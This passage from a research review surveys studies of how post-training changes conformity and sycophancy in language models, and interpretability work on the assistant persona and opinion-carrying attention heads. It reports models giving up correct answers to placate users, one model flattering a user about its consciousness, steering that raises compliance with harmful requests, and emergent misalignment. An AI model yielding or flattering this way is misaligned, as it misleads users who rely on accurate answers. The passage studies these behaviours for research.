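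The closest comparison to Asch's experiment is in *Conformity in Large Language Models*. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2 7B on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. Like Soffer and colleagues, they counted only questions that the model had answered correctly on its own. They told the model that it was a participant in an experiment, listed up to nine earlier participants who had all chosen the same wrong answer, and then asked for its answer.

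Instruction tuning lowered conformity in all four model families. The drop was large in Llama 3 and Gemma 2 but small in Mistral and Qwen2, whose base models already conformed little.

Base models might conform because they continue patterns in the text. After five lines that end in the same letter, the most likely next line ends in that letter too, whatever the question was. Zhu and colleagues found evidence of this kind of copying when they replaced the list of replies with a single sentence saying that all earlier participants had chosen B. Conformity dropped substantially, although the majority was the same size. If copying explains much of the base models' conformity, instruction tuning may have reduced it mainly by teaching models to treat the list as information rather than as a pattern to continue.

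Zhu and colleagues also tested Llama 3 8B for sycophancy, using trivia questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. The base model gave sycophantic answers 63.2 percent of the time and the instruction-tuned version 25.2 percent. These figures may exaggerate the difference. For both models, the rates of sycophantic and correct answers add up to 100 percent, so the test may have counted every error as sycophancy, and a base model makes more errors of all kinds.

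A model that conforms less to its peers may still defer to social norms. *Whose Norms?* (Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea, 2026) had models choose between a local custom and a person's own preference on questions such as whether to wait for the host before eating. Instruction tuning made Llama favor personal preference much more often and Qwen slightly more often, while DeepSeek and Mistral shifted toward the custom. Neither choice is wrong, so these shifts reflect a change in the models' priorities more than a change in their independence.

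### Push and firmness

Zhu and colleagues found that models conformed less on questions they had answered confidently. This complicates any comparison of base models with assistants, because post-training changes confidence as well. If an assistant changes its answer less often than its base model, it may be less influenced by other people's opinions, or it may just have been more confident in its answer.

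Yao and colleagues separate these possibilities by reading the probabilities that a model gives to the answer letters. They ask each question once as it stands and once with an added sentence such as "I think the answer is B." Then:

firmness = log p(own answer) − log p(suggested answer), without the sentence

push = firmness − the same difference with the sentence added

Firmness is how far the model's own answer leads the suggested one, and push is how much the sentence reduces that lead. The model can switch to the suggested answer only if push is at least as large as firmness. Both are measured in logits, and a change of one logit multiplies or divides the odds between the two answers by about 2.7.

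Push and firmness can both rise while fewer answers change. In an invented example with five questions, the user's opinion pushes the base model by 2.5 logits and the assistant by 3.5.

| Question | Base model's lead | Lead after the push | Assistant's lead | Lead after the push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | −2.0 | 2.0 | −1.5 |
| 2 | 1.0 | −1.5 | 4.0 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 2.0 | −0.5 | 8.0 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 3.0 | 0.5 | 12.0 | 8.5 |
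| 5 | 5.0 | 2.5 | 20.0 | 16.5 |

A negative lead means that the model prefers the suggested answer. The base model switched on three of the five questions and the assistant on one, even though the opinion moved the assistant further every time. On question 3, the base model started with odds of about 7 to 1 in favor of its own answer and ended slightly favoring the suggested one. The assistant's odds dropped from about 3,000 to 1 down to 90 to 1, so it still gave its original answer.

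Yao and colleagues measured push and firmness in 13 versions of open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They tested base models and assistants from the OLMo 2, Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Mistral families, as well as Tülu 3, a separate assistant that the Allen Institute for AI built on the Llama base model. For OLMo 2 and Tülu 3, they also tested the stages between the base model and the final assistant. For each model, they paired every question with 40 different sentences, which varied in certainty and were attributed to the user, a stranger, a professor or a note on a desk.

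Post-training multiplied the typical lead by 2 to 20, depending on the model family and question set, while MMLU accuracy changed by only a few points. Size had a much smaller effect. In a plain format, the 70-billion-parameter Llama base model had a typical lead of 3.5 logits, compared with 5.0 for the 8-billion-parameter assistant.

The base models already ranked sources in much the same order as the assistants. Yao and colleagues chose ten comparisons, one being that a professor's statement should sway a model more than a statement from a stranger who is nearly always wrong. Across model families and question sets, the base model and the assistant agreed on the direction in 196 of 200 cases. The order isn't always sensible, since a user who insists on an answer sways most of these models more than a professor who states one.

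The base models deferred only weakly to credible sources. Much of their shift toward a suggested answer came from seeing its letter in the prompt. The sentence "One of the listed options is B", which endorses nothing, had at least half the effect of a professor's statement. A professor's word or the user's opinion added only about one logit beyond the effect of that sentence, and a warning that the source was unreliable made almost no difference. Post-training increased this added effect to between two and four logits in OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, but left it about the same in the Llama family.

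Post-training made several of these models more responsive to what people told them, but also so much firmer that they changed fewer answers. That firmness helps when the model is right, but it also makes it harder for a user who knows better to correct a wrong answer.

### Size changes the result

De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026), in *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested 56 open models, from 0.3 to 32 billion parameters, on questions with one right and one wrong option. On questions that both a base model and its instruction-tuned version answered correctly alone, instruction tuning increased the lead by a median of 10.75 logits and the push by 2.67. The share of changed answers fell from 23.3 to 16.3 percent.

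Instruction tuning could increase both the lead and the push just by stretching the scale of the logits. Multiplying every logit by four, for example, would quadruple both without changing any answer. To check for this, De Marez and colleagues divided both quantities by the spread of each model's own leads. The difference in push then disappeared, but a clear gain in firmness remained. Relative to its own scale, a typical instruction-tuned model is about as easy to push as its base model, but it has to be pushed further before its answer changes.

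This benefit depends on model size. De Marez and colleagues compared 23 matched pairs under whichever kind of pressure worked best on each model, and the instruction-tuned version was more robust in 17. Five of the six exceptions had 4 billion parameters or fewer, and the other was Qwen3 14B. Among models below 7 billion parameters that instruction tuning made less robust, the median increase in changed answers was 42 percentage points. The average improvement of seven points is therefore a poor guide to any particular model, especially a small one.

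The effect of instruction tuning also depends on the kind of pressure. Tuning reduced answer changes by 9.1 points when the user stated a belief and by 6.3 when the prompt cited an expert, another person or a majority. It made almost no difference when the prompt offered a bribe. Citing a majority was among the weaker forms of pressure. Across all 56 models, it changed 21 percent of answers, compared with 55 percent for an expert's argument.

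In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reach the opposite conclusion about base models. They gave five base models and the assistants trained from them questions with seven kinds of misleading cue. The Llama 3.1 base model switched to the suggested wrong answer 11 times, and its assistant did so about 5,950 times. Gemma 2, Mistral and OLMo 2 showed similar contrasts. Only the Qwen2.5 base model switched more often than its assistant, 5,580 times against about 3,680.

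The difference in these counts can't come mainly from base models answering fewer questions correctly and so having fewer chances to switch. OLMo 2's switching rate on questions it could answer rose from 5.3 percent in the base model to 57.7 percent after the first stage of post-training. The choice of cues is a better explanation. Only one of the seven is a user's opinion. The others include irrelevant facts, examples with wrong answers, and a fabricated earlier reply attributed to the assistant, which the OLMo 2 assistant repeated about 99 percent of the time. Instruction tuning trains a model to use whatever is in the conversation, including misleading cues like these.

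The formats also differed. Yao and colleagues began the model's reply with "Answer:", so a base model could do little except name a letter, while Gupta and colleagues read the preferred letter directly after a chat message. The two studies that measured firmness are better evidence on the narrower question of whether a stated opinion changes more answers before or after post-training.

### When the user objects

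The results are quite different when the user pushes back after the model has answered. Yao and colleagues tested this by replying "Are you sure? I don't think that's right," which gives no reason and suggests no other answer. They sorted the questions into fifths by each model's confidence in its answer, to compare base models with assistants at similar confidence.

When correct answers were divided into fifths by firmness, the Llama and Mistral base models gave up at most 20 percent of the answers in any fifth, and almost none in the firmest. Qwen2.5's base model exceeded 20 percent only in its two least firm fifths. The released assistants gave up more than half of their least firm answers, and the Llama assistant gave up nearly all of them. In the firmest fifth, the assistants' rates ranged from 6 to 52 percent. At equal firmness, every post-trained version gave up more answers than its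 base model.

Naming an alternative made the assistants yield even more. They adopted the wrong answer on 12 to 52 percent of questions they knew when "I think the answer is B" came before the question, and on 61 to 100 percent when it came as a reply to their own answer. For most of them, the firmness of the original answer no longer did much to prevent switching. OLMo 2 switched on all of its firmest answers at each stage of post-training. The exception was Qwen2.5's assistant, which gave up only about a quarter of its firmest answers, fewer than its base model did.

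Yao and colleagues call this behavior compliance, because a model weighing evidence would give up its weakest answers much more readily than its strongest. The term seems fair, since the models had the same question and the same sentence in both arrangements, and only the order changed. An objection may carry real information, as users who bother to object are often right, but the model should still yield less when it has good reason to be sure.

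This is the best evidence that post-training introduces a form of yielding, but it comes from only three base models because OLMo 2's base model stopped answering with a letter after the user's reply. Yao and colleagues also cite an experiment in which smaller base models changed about half their answers when similarly challenged.

### Yielding that precedes post-training

A much larger study, Huang and Cai's *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026), finds that models yield in conversation well before post-training. It covered 741 saved versions from 30 lines of open models, including 504 from the middle of pretraining, the training that produces a base model. Most of the questions were short moral accounts, such as one in which the narrator puts peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly allergy.

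Huang and Cai wrote the model's first verdict themselves, "wrong" in half the trials and "acceptable" in the other half. The user then disagreed, asked whether the model was sure, or made a neutral remark about having looked at the question again. The neutral remark matters because some models drop a verdict for no reason at all. At the end of its first phase of pretraining, OLMo 3 7B reversed 46 percent of verdicts after the neutral remark. Huang and Cai therefore measure:

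capitulation = reversals after the user disagrees − reversals after the neutral remark

By this measure, OLMo 3 7B's capitulation rose from 24 to 59 percentage points within 2,000 training steps late in pretraining, just after its developers added data containing instructions. K2-Horizon, another open model, capitulated from the earliest version available. Capitulation in the Swiss model Apertus stayed low until post-training, which raised it from 10 points to about 30. Across 29 model lines, capitulation typically rose or fell by 11 points between the base model and the final release.

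These results are in some tension with those of Yao and colleagues, but the two studies tested base models differently. Yao and colleagues tested whether the model kept a correct answer it had chosen, while Huang and Cai tested whether it kept a verdict that someone else had written for it. In one of Huang and Cai's two versions, this was usually a verdict the model would have rejected. A base model may not favour such an answer to begin with, so even a small push can overturn it. Moral judgements also leave more room for doubt than exam questions.

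Together, the studies suggest that base models will go along with a disagreeing user when they have little reason to keep the first answer. Post-training adds a tendency to give up answers even when the model has good reason to keep them.

Post-training also largely determines which questions a model yields on. For Tülu 3 8B, Huang and Cai could predict the final model's weak points far better from its previous stage of training than from another assistant built on the same base. Using the previous stage removed 85 percent of the remaining prediction error, while using the other assistant removed 19 percent. Hermes 3 and Meta's own assistant also differ, though both are built on the Llama 3.1 8B base model. On the peanut question, the user's disagreement raised the chance of a reversal from 12 to 94 percent in Hermes 3, but only from 49 to 60 percent in Meta's assistant.

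### Which stage of post-training is responsible

If raters' preferences cause sycophancy, sycophancy should grow when developers train on those preferences, not during supervised fine-tuning, the earlier stage in which the model trains on example conversations. Direct preference optimization, a common method for preference training, trains the model on pairs of chosen and rejected answers without a separate preference model.

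Blank and colleagues tested OLMo 3 7B at each training stage on 1,000 exam questions that it had answered correctly, challenging its answers with 11 objections that ranged from "Are you sure?" to "That's wrong! Correct yourself immediately." The model gave up 12 percent of its answers after supervised fine-tuning and 32 percent after preference training. This increase fits the standard explanation.

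The preference data did not favor agreement. No human raters had compared the answers. For about half the pairs, Qwen3 32B had written every chosen answer and the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B every rejected one. GPT-4.1 had judged most of the rest. Blank and colleagues found that 5.9 percent of the chosen answers and 6.4 percent of the rejected ones agreed with a view in the prompt. When only one answer in a pair endorsed a false claim by the user, it was the chosen one 10.6 percent of the time.

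The data did contain a consistent difference between the two models that wrote the answers. When users object, Qwen3 32B gives up its answers 22.5 times as often as Qwen3 0.6B. OLMo 3 apparently picked up this tendency by learning to write more like the large model and less like the small one, although hardly any of the examples showed a user objecting. When Blank and colleagues swapped the labels, so that the small model's answers became the chosen ones, the new model gave up only 0.6 percent of its answers. Across 15 models they trained on answers from different pairs of models, the ratio between the rates at which each pair gave up answers predicted most of the variation in the trained models' rates.

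This shows that preference training can make a model more sycophantic even when its own data contains no preference for sycophantic answers. It doesn't refute the standard explanation, because Qwen3 32B must have got its habit from somewhere, and human raters may have been involved at that point.

Preference training does not always increase capitulation. In Tülu 3, Blank and colleagues and Yao and colleagues both found that capitulation was slightly or clearly lower after preference training than before it. In OLMo 2, Yao and colleagues found that it grew at every stage. Every model that Yao and colleagues could measure after supervised fine-tuning already gave up more answers to a bare challenge than its base model did. Example conversations may be enough to teach the habit, perhaps because the assistant in them normally accepts a correction, but nobody has tested this by removing the examples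 in which it does.

### Why base models are hard to test

Because a base model only continues a text, differences between studies can come from how the researchers got an answer out of it.

| Study | How the base model saw the question | Whose answer came under pressure | Control for weaker knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | List of participants' replies | The model's own, from a separate round | Only questions it got right alone |
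| Yao and colleagues | Plain text and chat format | The model's own | Only known questions, compared at equal firmness |
| De Marez and colleagues | Plain multiple-choice question | The model's own, from a neutral prompt | Questions that both versions knew |
| Gupta and colleagues | The assistant's chat format | Usually the model's own, from a prompt without the cue | Only questions it got right without the cue |
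| Huang and Cai | Text labeled "User" and "Assistant" | One written by the researchers | Comprehension test and neutral remark |

The chat format is a possible confound, because a base model may never have learned what its markers mean. Yao and colleagues ran base models in the chat format and assistants in plain text, and the main results held in both. But when they labeled the speakers "User" and "Assistant", the OLMo 2 base model stopped giving the user more weight than the professor. In Huang and Cai's study, early versions of OLMo 3 failed a basic comprehension test in the chat format, so the jump during pretraining is visible only with the plain labels.

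De Marez and colleagues also require at least one correct answer in 20 attempts without answer options, so that lucky guesses don't count as knowledge. A base model and its assistant may still know the answers to different questions, so the researchers compare them only on questions where both pass.

A harder problem to solve is that some base models are no longer trained on ordinary text alone. OLMo 3's pretraining data included instructions. Gupta and colleagues note that Qwen2.5's developers used earlier Qwen assistants to filter its pretraining data and to write part of it. That might explain why the Qwen2.5 base model follows cues so readily, though they couldn't test this. If a base model has already learned from an assistant's writing, comparing it with its post-trained version will understate the effect of post-training.

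### Which kinds of yielding change

The clearest effect of post-training is that models yield more to the user in conversation. Assistants retract answers that base models keep, sometimes regardless of how sure they were. But post-training made models yield less to a unanimous majority in all four model families that Zhu and colleagues tested. In models above about 7 billion parameters, a stated opinion also usually changes fewer answers after post-training. It mostly doesn't change how models rank their sources.

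The pattern fits Soffer and colleagues' argument that training rewards agreement with the user and not with third parties. It also means that "compliant" describes the assistant poorly in an Asch-style experiment, where the pressure comes from peers, and better when the user objects and gives the same wrong answer.

These conclusions rest mainly on older open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the conversational result may not carry over to current systems. Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues found in *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) that eight recent assistants gave up well-established facts in only 1.3 percent of conversations, even after three rounds of pushback. The comparisons also don't cover obedience. Post-training presumably makes a model less likely to obey an order to hurt someone, but none of these studies gave a base model and its assistant the same harmful order.

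## Where the assistant sits among characters inside the model

Researchers with access to a model's internals can compare the network's activity when it answers as the assistant with its activity when it answers as an assigned character. In the open models they have studied, the assistant lies at one extreme of a map that also includes hundreds of characters. The assigned characters also retain much of the assistant, so the two aren't fully separate.

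Each layer of a language model produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or part of a word). Each list can be treated as an arrow in a space with many dimensions, like the lists that Tan and Lee compared. Some directions in this space correspond to recognizable things, such as a formal tone. Researchers check what a direction does by steering, which means adding an arrow in that direction to the activations while the model writes and seeing how the text changes.

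### Mapping the characters

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) mapped the characters that the chat models Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B can play. The study used 275 roles, from lawyers and gamers to ghosts and oracles, with five system prompts for each. Under every prompt, the model answered the same 240 questions, such as how it views people who take credit for others' work, for a total of 1,200 answers per role.

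Another model judged how fully each answer played the part, and Lu and colleagues discarded answers that didn't play it at all. They averaged the activations over the remaining answers to get a role vector, which represents the model in that role. Some roles had two vectors, one from answers that played the part fully and one from answers in which the model still called itself an AI. For the default assistant, the model answered the same questions with no system prompt or with a neutral one such as "Respond as yourself".

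Principal component analysis then found the direction along which the role vectors differed most, the direction at right angles to it that captured most of the remaining difference, and so on. If roles differed only in formality and cheerfulness, two such directions, or components, would be enough to place all of them. Depending on the model, 4 to 19 components accounted for 70 percent of the variation among roles.

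The main component is nearly the same in all three models. Bards, ghosts and tricksters are near one end, and evaluators, reviewers and consultants are near the other. The later components are harder to interpret and differ more between models. In Qwen and Llama, the second component runs roughly from collective beings, such as swarms and hives, to individuals, such as teenagers.

Lu and colleagues measured where the assistant's average activation falls along each of the top ten components, on a scale where the lowest role is 0 and the highest is 1. The position score is calculated the same way, but from yielding rates instead of activations. On the main component, the assistant was 0.03 from one end. On the others, it was between 0.27 and 0.50 from the nearer end, where 0.50 is the exact middle.

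The assistant is one more character in the sense that the same ten components describe both it and a pirate. It is unremarkable on nine of them, but hardly any role is more extreme on the component that separates characters most. Its extreme position is partly a result of the method. The map includes vectors from answers in which the model only partly played the role, so the main component may partly measure how much of the assistant remained in each answer. The range also depends on the list of roles, and a list with more office workers and fewer ghosts might have put the assistant somewhere less extreme.

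The assistant's position at the edge of the map doesn't predict how often it yields, because the main component doesn't order characters from meek to stubborn. In both Gemma and Llama, the fool and the zealot are among the five roles least similar to the assistant, yet a zealot would presumably resist a majority that a fool might follow. The map's components also explain only 19 to 34 percent of the variation in activations during ordinary chats, so whatever controls yielding could lie outside them.

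### Steering toward and away from the assistant

The assistant axis is the assistant's average activation minus the average for fully played roles, and it points in much the same direction as the main component. When Lu and colleagues steered models away from the assistant, the models took on assigned roles more completely. Qwen normally answered that it was a language model from Alibaba even when assigned the role of an economist, but after steering it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Stronger steering often produced mystical, theatrical prose.

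Steering along the axis also changed how often the models complied with harmful requests. Lu and colleagues used 1,100 prompts that assigned a character likely to help with such requests, such as an eco-extremist. The models gave harmful answers 65.3 to 88.5 percent of the time, compared with 0.5 to 4.5 percent when they got the requests without a character. Steering toward the assistant significantly reduced the harmful answers, usually because the model offered a harmless alternative instead of refusing. Steering away from the assistant slightly increased harmful answers.

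A milder intervention, activation capping, acts only when the model strays too far from the assistant:

new activation = h − v × min(h · v − τ, 0)

Here h is the activation, v is a vector of length 1 along the axis, h · v is how far the activation extends toward the assistant, and τ is the minimum allowed value of h · v. If τ is 5, the formula adds 3 along the axis when h · v is 2 and changes nothing when h · v is 7. Capping several layers at once in Qwen and Llama reduced harmful answers to the character prompts by nearly 60 percent without lowering overall performance on four ability tests.

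The results suggest that the assistant is less obedient to harmful requests than many characters it can play, which fits the higher refusal rate that Bose found without a persona. But a character's distance from the assistant is only moderately related to harm. The angel and demon roles, for example, are about equally far from the assistant, though the demon is more harmful. Lu and colleagues also asked a harmful question after the model had given an unrelated answer in one of the 275 roles. The first answer's position on the axis correlated with harm in the second at 0.39 to 0.52.

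Steering base models along the same axis shows that the axis already has some meaning before post-training. When given the opening "My job is to", the steered base versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B more often described supportive work such as therapy or consulting. They also more often described themselves as friendly, kind or helpful. Similarly, *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that trait directions from early in pretraining still steer the finished assistant. Post-training seems to build the assistant partly out of helpful human characters, although a base model can respond to the axis without containing an assistant.

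### Does the axis control agreement?

Lu and colleagues offer only individual conversations as evidence about agreement with the user. In one, a simulated user came to believe that Qwen was conscious and mentioned that family members were worried. As Qwen drifted away from the assistant end of the axis, it wrote, "You are a pioneer of the new kind of mind". With capping, it gave more cautious answers. The flattery came from a model that had partly left the assistant character, but a single staged conversation can't show how often this happens.

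*Playing Devil's Advocate* (Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues, 2026) used Lu and colleagues' role vectors to measure agreement with users systematically. The researchers gave Gemma 2 27B and Qwen 3 32B philosophical questions on which the user had already stated an opinion. Without steering, Gemma chose the user's answer 59.7 percent of the time and Qwen 84 percent. The researchers then steered the models with vectors pointing from the assistant toward a particular role. This avoids one problem with Bose's trait personas, because the prompt doesn't contain a description of the character that the model could follow as an instruction.

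In Gemma, steering toward the Skeptic, Judge or Devil's Advocate reduced agreement by 8.7 to 9.6 percentage points, while steering toward the Peacekeeper, Pacifist or Collaborator raised it by at most 1.8. The assistant's position score among these six is therefore 9.6 / (9.6 + 1.8) = 0.84, near the agreeable end. But ten random steering vectors of the same length as the Peacekeeper's raised agreement by an average of 3.0 points, so the small increases from the agreeable roles may be noise. There is good evidence of a character more critical than Gemma's assistant, but very little evidence of a more agreeable one.

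Qwen's results are harder to interpret. The critical roles reduced its agreement too, but steering in random directions also had large and varied effects. Steering along the assistant axis reduced agreement slightly in Gemma and strongly in Qwen. Kelkar and colleagues don't specify whether they steered toward the assistant or away from it, so the result can't show whether being more like the assistant makes a model more agreeable.

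### The assistant inside its personas

A role vector averages everything the model does in a role, so it can't show which parts of the assistant remain. A sparse autoencoder gives a more detailed view. It is a small, separate network that researchers train to rebuild each activation from a large dictionary of directions, called features, using only a few at a time. That limit encourages each feature to stand for one recognizable thing, such as dogs or a childlike tone.

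In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) used this method on Gemma 3 4B, with a dictionary of about 65,000 features for each of three layers. The model answered emotional messages either as the default assistant or as one of four personas: a janitor, an English teacher called Jane, a factory robot and a dog. It also wrote stories in which a character expressed an emotion. The researchers selected features that were common and that distinguished the settings, then steered the model with each one to see its effect.

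Some features gave the model typical assistant traits, such as offering help or comforting the user. On average, these features were active in 82 percent of the assistant's answers and 57 percent of the personas' answers. One feature, which made the model validate the user's feelings, was active in at least 99.5 percent of answers from the assistant and from every persona, including the dog. In the stories, features for the assistant's traits and identity were active in at most 2.2 percent of samples, except for one feature in the earliest of the three layers. Llama 3.1 8B showed the same contrast, with 74 percent for the assistant, 56 percent for personas and at most 0.1 percent for stories.

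Danilov and colleagues also found features that distinguish detached from immersed writing. One was active in 4 percent of the assistant's answers, 45 percent of Jane's, at least 97 percent of the other personas' and every story. When the researchers suppressed such features, the model wrote like an assistant trying to portray a character. A persona in a chat therefore seems to combine much of the assistant with some immersion, while a story character has only the immersion.

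Part of this has a simpler explanation. A chat persona is talking to a user and a story character isn't, so features for comforting the user or offering help have little use in a story. The personas and the story characters were also different people by design, though putting Jane in both settings would remove that difference. The evidence comes from only four personas, short answers and emotional messages, to which almost any caring speaker would respond with sympathy.

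*Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) reports that Sofroniew and colleagues found more overlap between the model's own voice and its stories. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the directions they found for the current speaker's emotions overlap with directions taken from third-person stories. So the assistant and a story character may share representations of emotion even if the character lacks the assistant's habits.

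An experiment on sycophancy supports the idea that having an addressee, the person a text speaks to, matters. In *No Matter Who You Are*, Sun, Jun and colleagues (2026) looked for features that respond to signs of an addressee. When they amplified one in Gemma 2 9B's assistant, the share of correct answers it reversed after being challenged rose from 75 to 85 percent. The equivalent change in the base model lowered the share slightly. Llama's base model was a partial exception, because suppressing one such feature cut its reversals from 48 to 29 percent but barely changed other forms of sycophancy. If having an addressee makes the assistant yield, a persona in a chat should inherit that tendency from it.

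### What this means for the range of personas

The position score assumes that the personas it compares with the assistant are independent of it. If a persona in a conformity study is really the assistant playing someone, changing the assistant also changes the persona. Suppose an assistant yields on 20 percent of trials and its personas on 10 to 50 percent, for a score of 0.25. New training then makes the assistant and every persona yield less often, so the assistant yields on 10 percent and the personas on 0 to 40 percent. The score is still 0.25, although the model now yields less in every role.

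Shared habits would also tend to keep the personas' rates close to the assistant's. This may be another reason for Li and colleagues' narrow ranges, besides the weak effect of demographic labels. It would also make a result outside the range, like Gemini's in problem solving, more informative, because the persona must have changed something that the shared features didn't determine.

How much the personas depend on the assistant probably varies with the prompt. Bose and Li and colleagues assigned their personas to a chat model, much as Danilov and colleagues did. Aher and colleagues had a model continue a document about Ms. Wagner, and Zakazov and colleagues told a story about "The Teacher", so their subjects are closer to story characters and may depend less on the assistant. Danilov and colleagues didn't measure yielding to a majority or an order. Running the same conformity task with "You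 are Jane" and with a story about Jane would show whether the type of prompt affects yielding.

The dependence is also incomplete. In Bose's minimal-groups experiment, giving the model a one-sentence persona removed most of the assistant's refusals. Any assistant features that remained in those personas weren't enough to preserve that behavior.

### The parts that carry a user's opinion

The studies of characters start with a speaker and examine what the network does. In *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) started with the yielding. They looked for the attention heads responsible for it, the components that move information from one place in the text to another. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 attention heads.

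The researchers used science questions that the model answered correctly alone but got wrong after the user wrote, for example, "I believe the answer is (B)". They ran each question with and without the opinion. They then replaced one head's output in the run with the opinion by its output from the run without it, and checked how far the model returned to the right answer:

effect = (gap after replacement − gap with opinion) / (gap without opinion − gap with opinion)

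The gap is the right answer's logit minus the suggested answer's logit. If the gap is 4 without the opinion, −2 with it and −1.4 after the replacement, the effect is 0.6 / 6 = 0.1, so that head accounts for a tenth of the shift.

At around layer 12 in Llama, the opinion reached the place where the answer forms, before the model began to retrieve an answer at layer 17. A small group of attention heads in these earlier layers carried the opinion. Replacing the outputs of the four strongest heads reduced the share of questions on which the model followed the user from 100 to 13.5 percent. Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B had similar heads, but the opinion was spread across more of them.

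Eight of the ten strongest heads were the same when the user described the wrong answer without naming it, and also when the user proposed the wrong answer after the model had given the right one. Only four were the same when the user just asked whether the model was sure, and other heads then seemed to suppress the model's original answer. This fits the finding by Yao and colleagues that post-training can affect responses to these forms of pressure differently, and it makes both harder to explain with a single "sycophantic character".

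To see where the opinion heads came from, Chen and colleagues repeated the analysis on the Llama base model. They replaced "I believe the answer is (B)" with "The answer is (B)", because a base model has no fixed convention about who "I" refers to. The early heads carry the opinion, and the late heads retrieve the answer.

| Measure | Early heads | Late heads |
|---|---|---|
| Shared among the ten strongest in each model | 7 | 9 |
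| Correlation between base model and assistant | 0.68 | 0.96 |
| Average effect in the base model | 0.051 | 0.117 |
| Average effect in the assistant | 0.116 | 0.118 |

The opinion heads therefore existed before post-training. Post-training more than doubled the average effect of the ten that are strongest in the assistant. Choosing heads by their strength in the assistant tends to exaggerate the growth, since some will be on the list by luck. But the late heads showed no growth, so luck is unlikely to explain the whole difference. Across all the early heads, the increase was about a third.

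The effect is measured as a share of each model's own shift, on questions where both models gave in. A doubled effect therefore means that these heads account for a larger share of the shift in the assistant than in the base model, not that the assistant follows the user twice as often. The prompt formats also differed, since only the assistant had a chat template.

The base model's heads responded to a plain claim in a text with no user and no assistant. So at least part of the assistant's yielding uses machinery that isn't specific to the assistant. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether a persona uses the same heads. If removing those heads made an agreeable persona as firm as a stubborn one, the two characters would differ mainly in how strongly they use a shared mechanism.

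### From resemblance to cause

A model that yields may have activations in a direction that resembles the assistant without that direction causing it to yield. The assistant's average activation contains everything typical of its answers, including their vocabulary and layout. Kelkar and colleagues found that the role vectors that reduced agreement were almost at right angles to a direction built to capture sycophancy. A direction built for one purpose may also capture something broader. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) found that its sycophancy direction captured agreement in general, so steering against it also made the model agree less with correct statements. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, caution that the match between training data and a sycophancy direction doesn't prove that the data caused the behavior.

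An experiment with a unanimous majority shows that information can be detectable in a model's activations without determining its answer. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) asked models to complete statements about facts such as the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands. Each model first answered alone. Three scripted peers then gave the capital of a different country, and no one named either country. In three of the four models, Ni and Zou could still detect the original country in the activations when the model gave in. The fourth, Llama 3.1 8B, showed almost no trace of it until they hid the model's own earlier answer.

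If that trace controlled the answer, strengthening it should restore the correct capital. This worked in both Qwen models but not in Gemma, even though the country was about as easy to detect in Gemma as in the larger Qwen. So a model can retain the information it needs to resist a majority without that information determining its answer.

Most of these studies used open models with at most 70 billion parameters, which are well behind current systems. None steered a model along the assistant axis during a conformity task. The direct test would steer a model in both directions along that axis during the blind line task, use random vectors of the same length as a control, and count how many answers change.

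## What simulator accounts predict and how the findings bear on them

The experiments fit the idea that post-training selects and reshapes a character the base model could already play, but they fit some rival ideas almost as well. The people who proposed these accounts wanted to explain what a language model is and wrote little about how often it would give way to a majority or a dissatisfied user. Each account still has implications for yielding, and they differ on whether the assistant's rate of yielding falls within the range of the model's personas, how much a persona prompt changes that rate, and whether post-training shifts it for the assistant alone or for every persona.

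### A simulator and its characters

The simulator account took shape in 2022, in online writing about base models such as GPT-3. It compares the network to the laws of physics. Those laws govern a student taking an exam, but any mistakes are the student's, since other students under the same laws get the answers right. Similarly, a base model can produce a timid character from one prompt and a defiant one from another, and neither temperament belongs to the network. Pretraining rewards accurate prediction whoever is speaking, so it does not favor characters who agree.

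Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, apply this idea to chatbots. They argue that many characters fit the opening lines of a conversation and that the range narrows as the conversation goes on, so the model doesn't commit to one character at the start. In their example, a chatbot playing twenty questions agrees to think of an object but doesn't pick one. It only keeps its answers consistent with each other, and if the user regenerates the final reply, it may name a different object that fits just as well.

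Shanahan and colleagues conclude that a base model has no authentic voice and that a chatbot is "role-play all the way down". But they limit the argument to base models and warn that fine-tuning may blur the distinction between the simulator and its characters. Nearly every assistant in the conformity and obedience experiments had gone through post-training, so the original account makes no firm prediction about them.

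### The persona selection model

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, extend the idea to post-trained models. On their account, a base model learns to simulate many people, fictional characters and machines, and post-training then selects and refines one character, the Assistant. They compare the network's relation to the Assistant, roughly, to an author's relation to a character. Anthropic's shorter statement of the idea, *persona selection model*, adds that the refinements happen "roughly within the space of existing personas".

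This account, unlike the simulator account, makes predictions about training. If a developer trains a model on some answer, the Assistant should become more like the sort of person who would give that answer, even in unrelated situations. The best-known support is emergent misalignment, in which models trained to write insecure code for people who hadn't asked for it went on to express a desire to harm humans. Someone who slips security holes into another person's program is more likely to be malicious, so the code is evidence about the character. The effect goes away when the training prompts request insecure code, because writing it on request isn't a sign of malice.

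The same reasoning applies to yielding. If the assistant in a training example drops a correct answer to placate a user, that suggests someone eager to please, who might also flatter people or carry out dubious orders. Dropping a wrong answer after a good objection suggests an open-minded person instead. Training on these two kinds of retraction should therefore produce different assistants.

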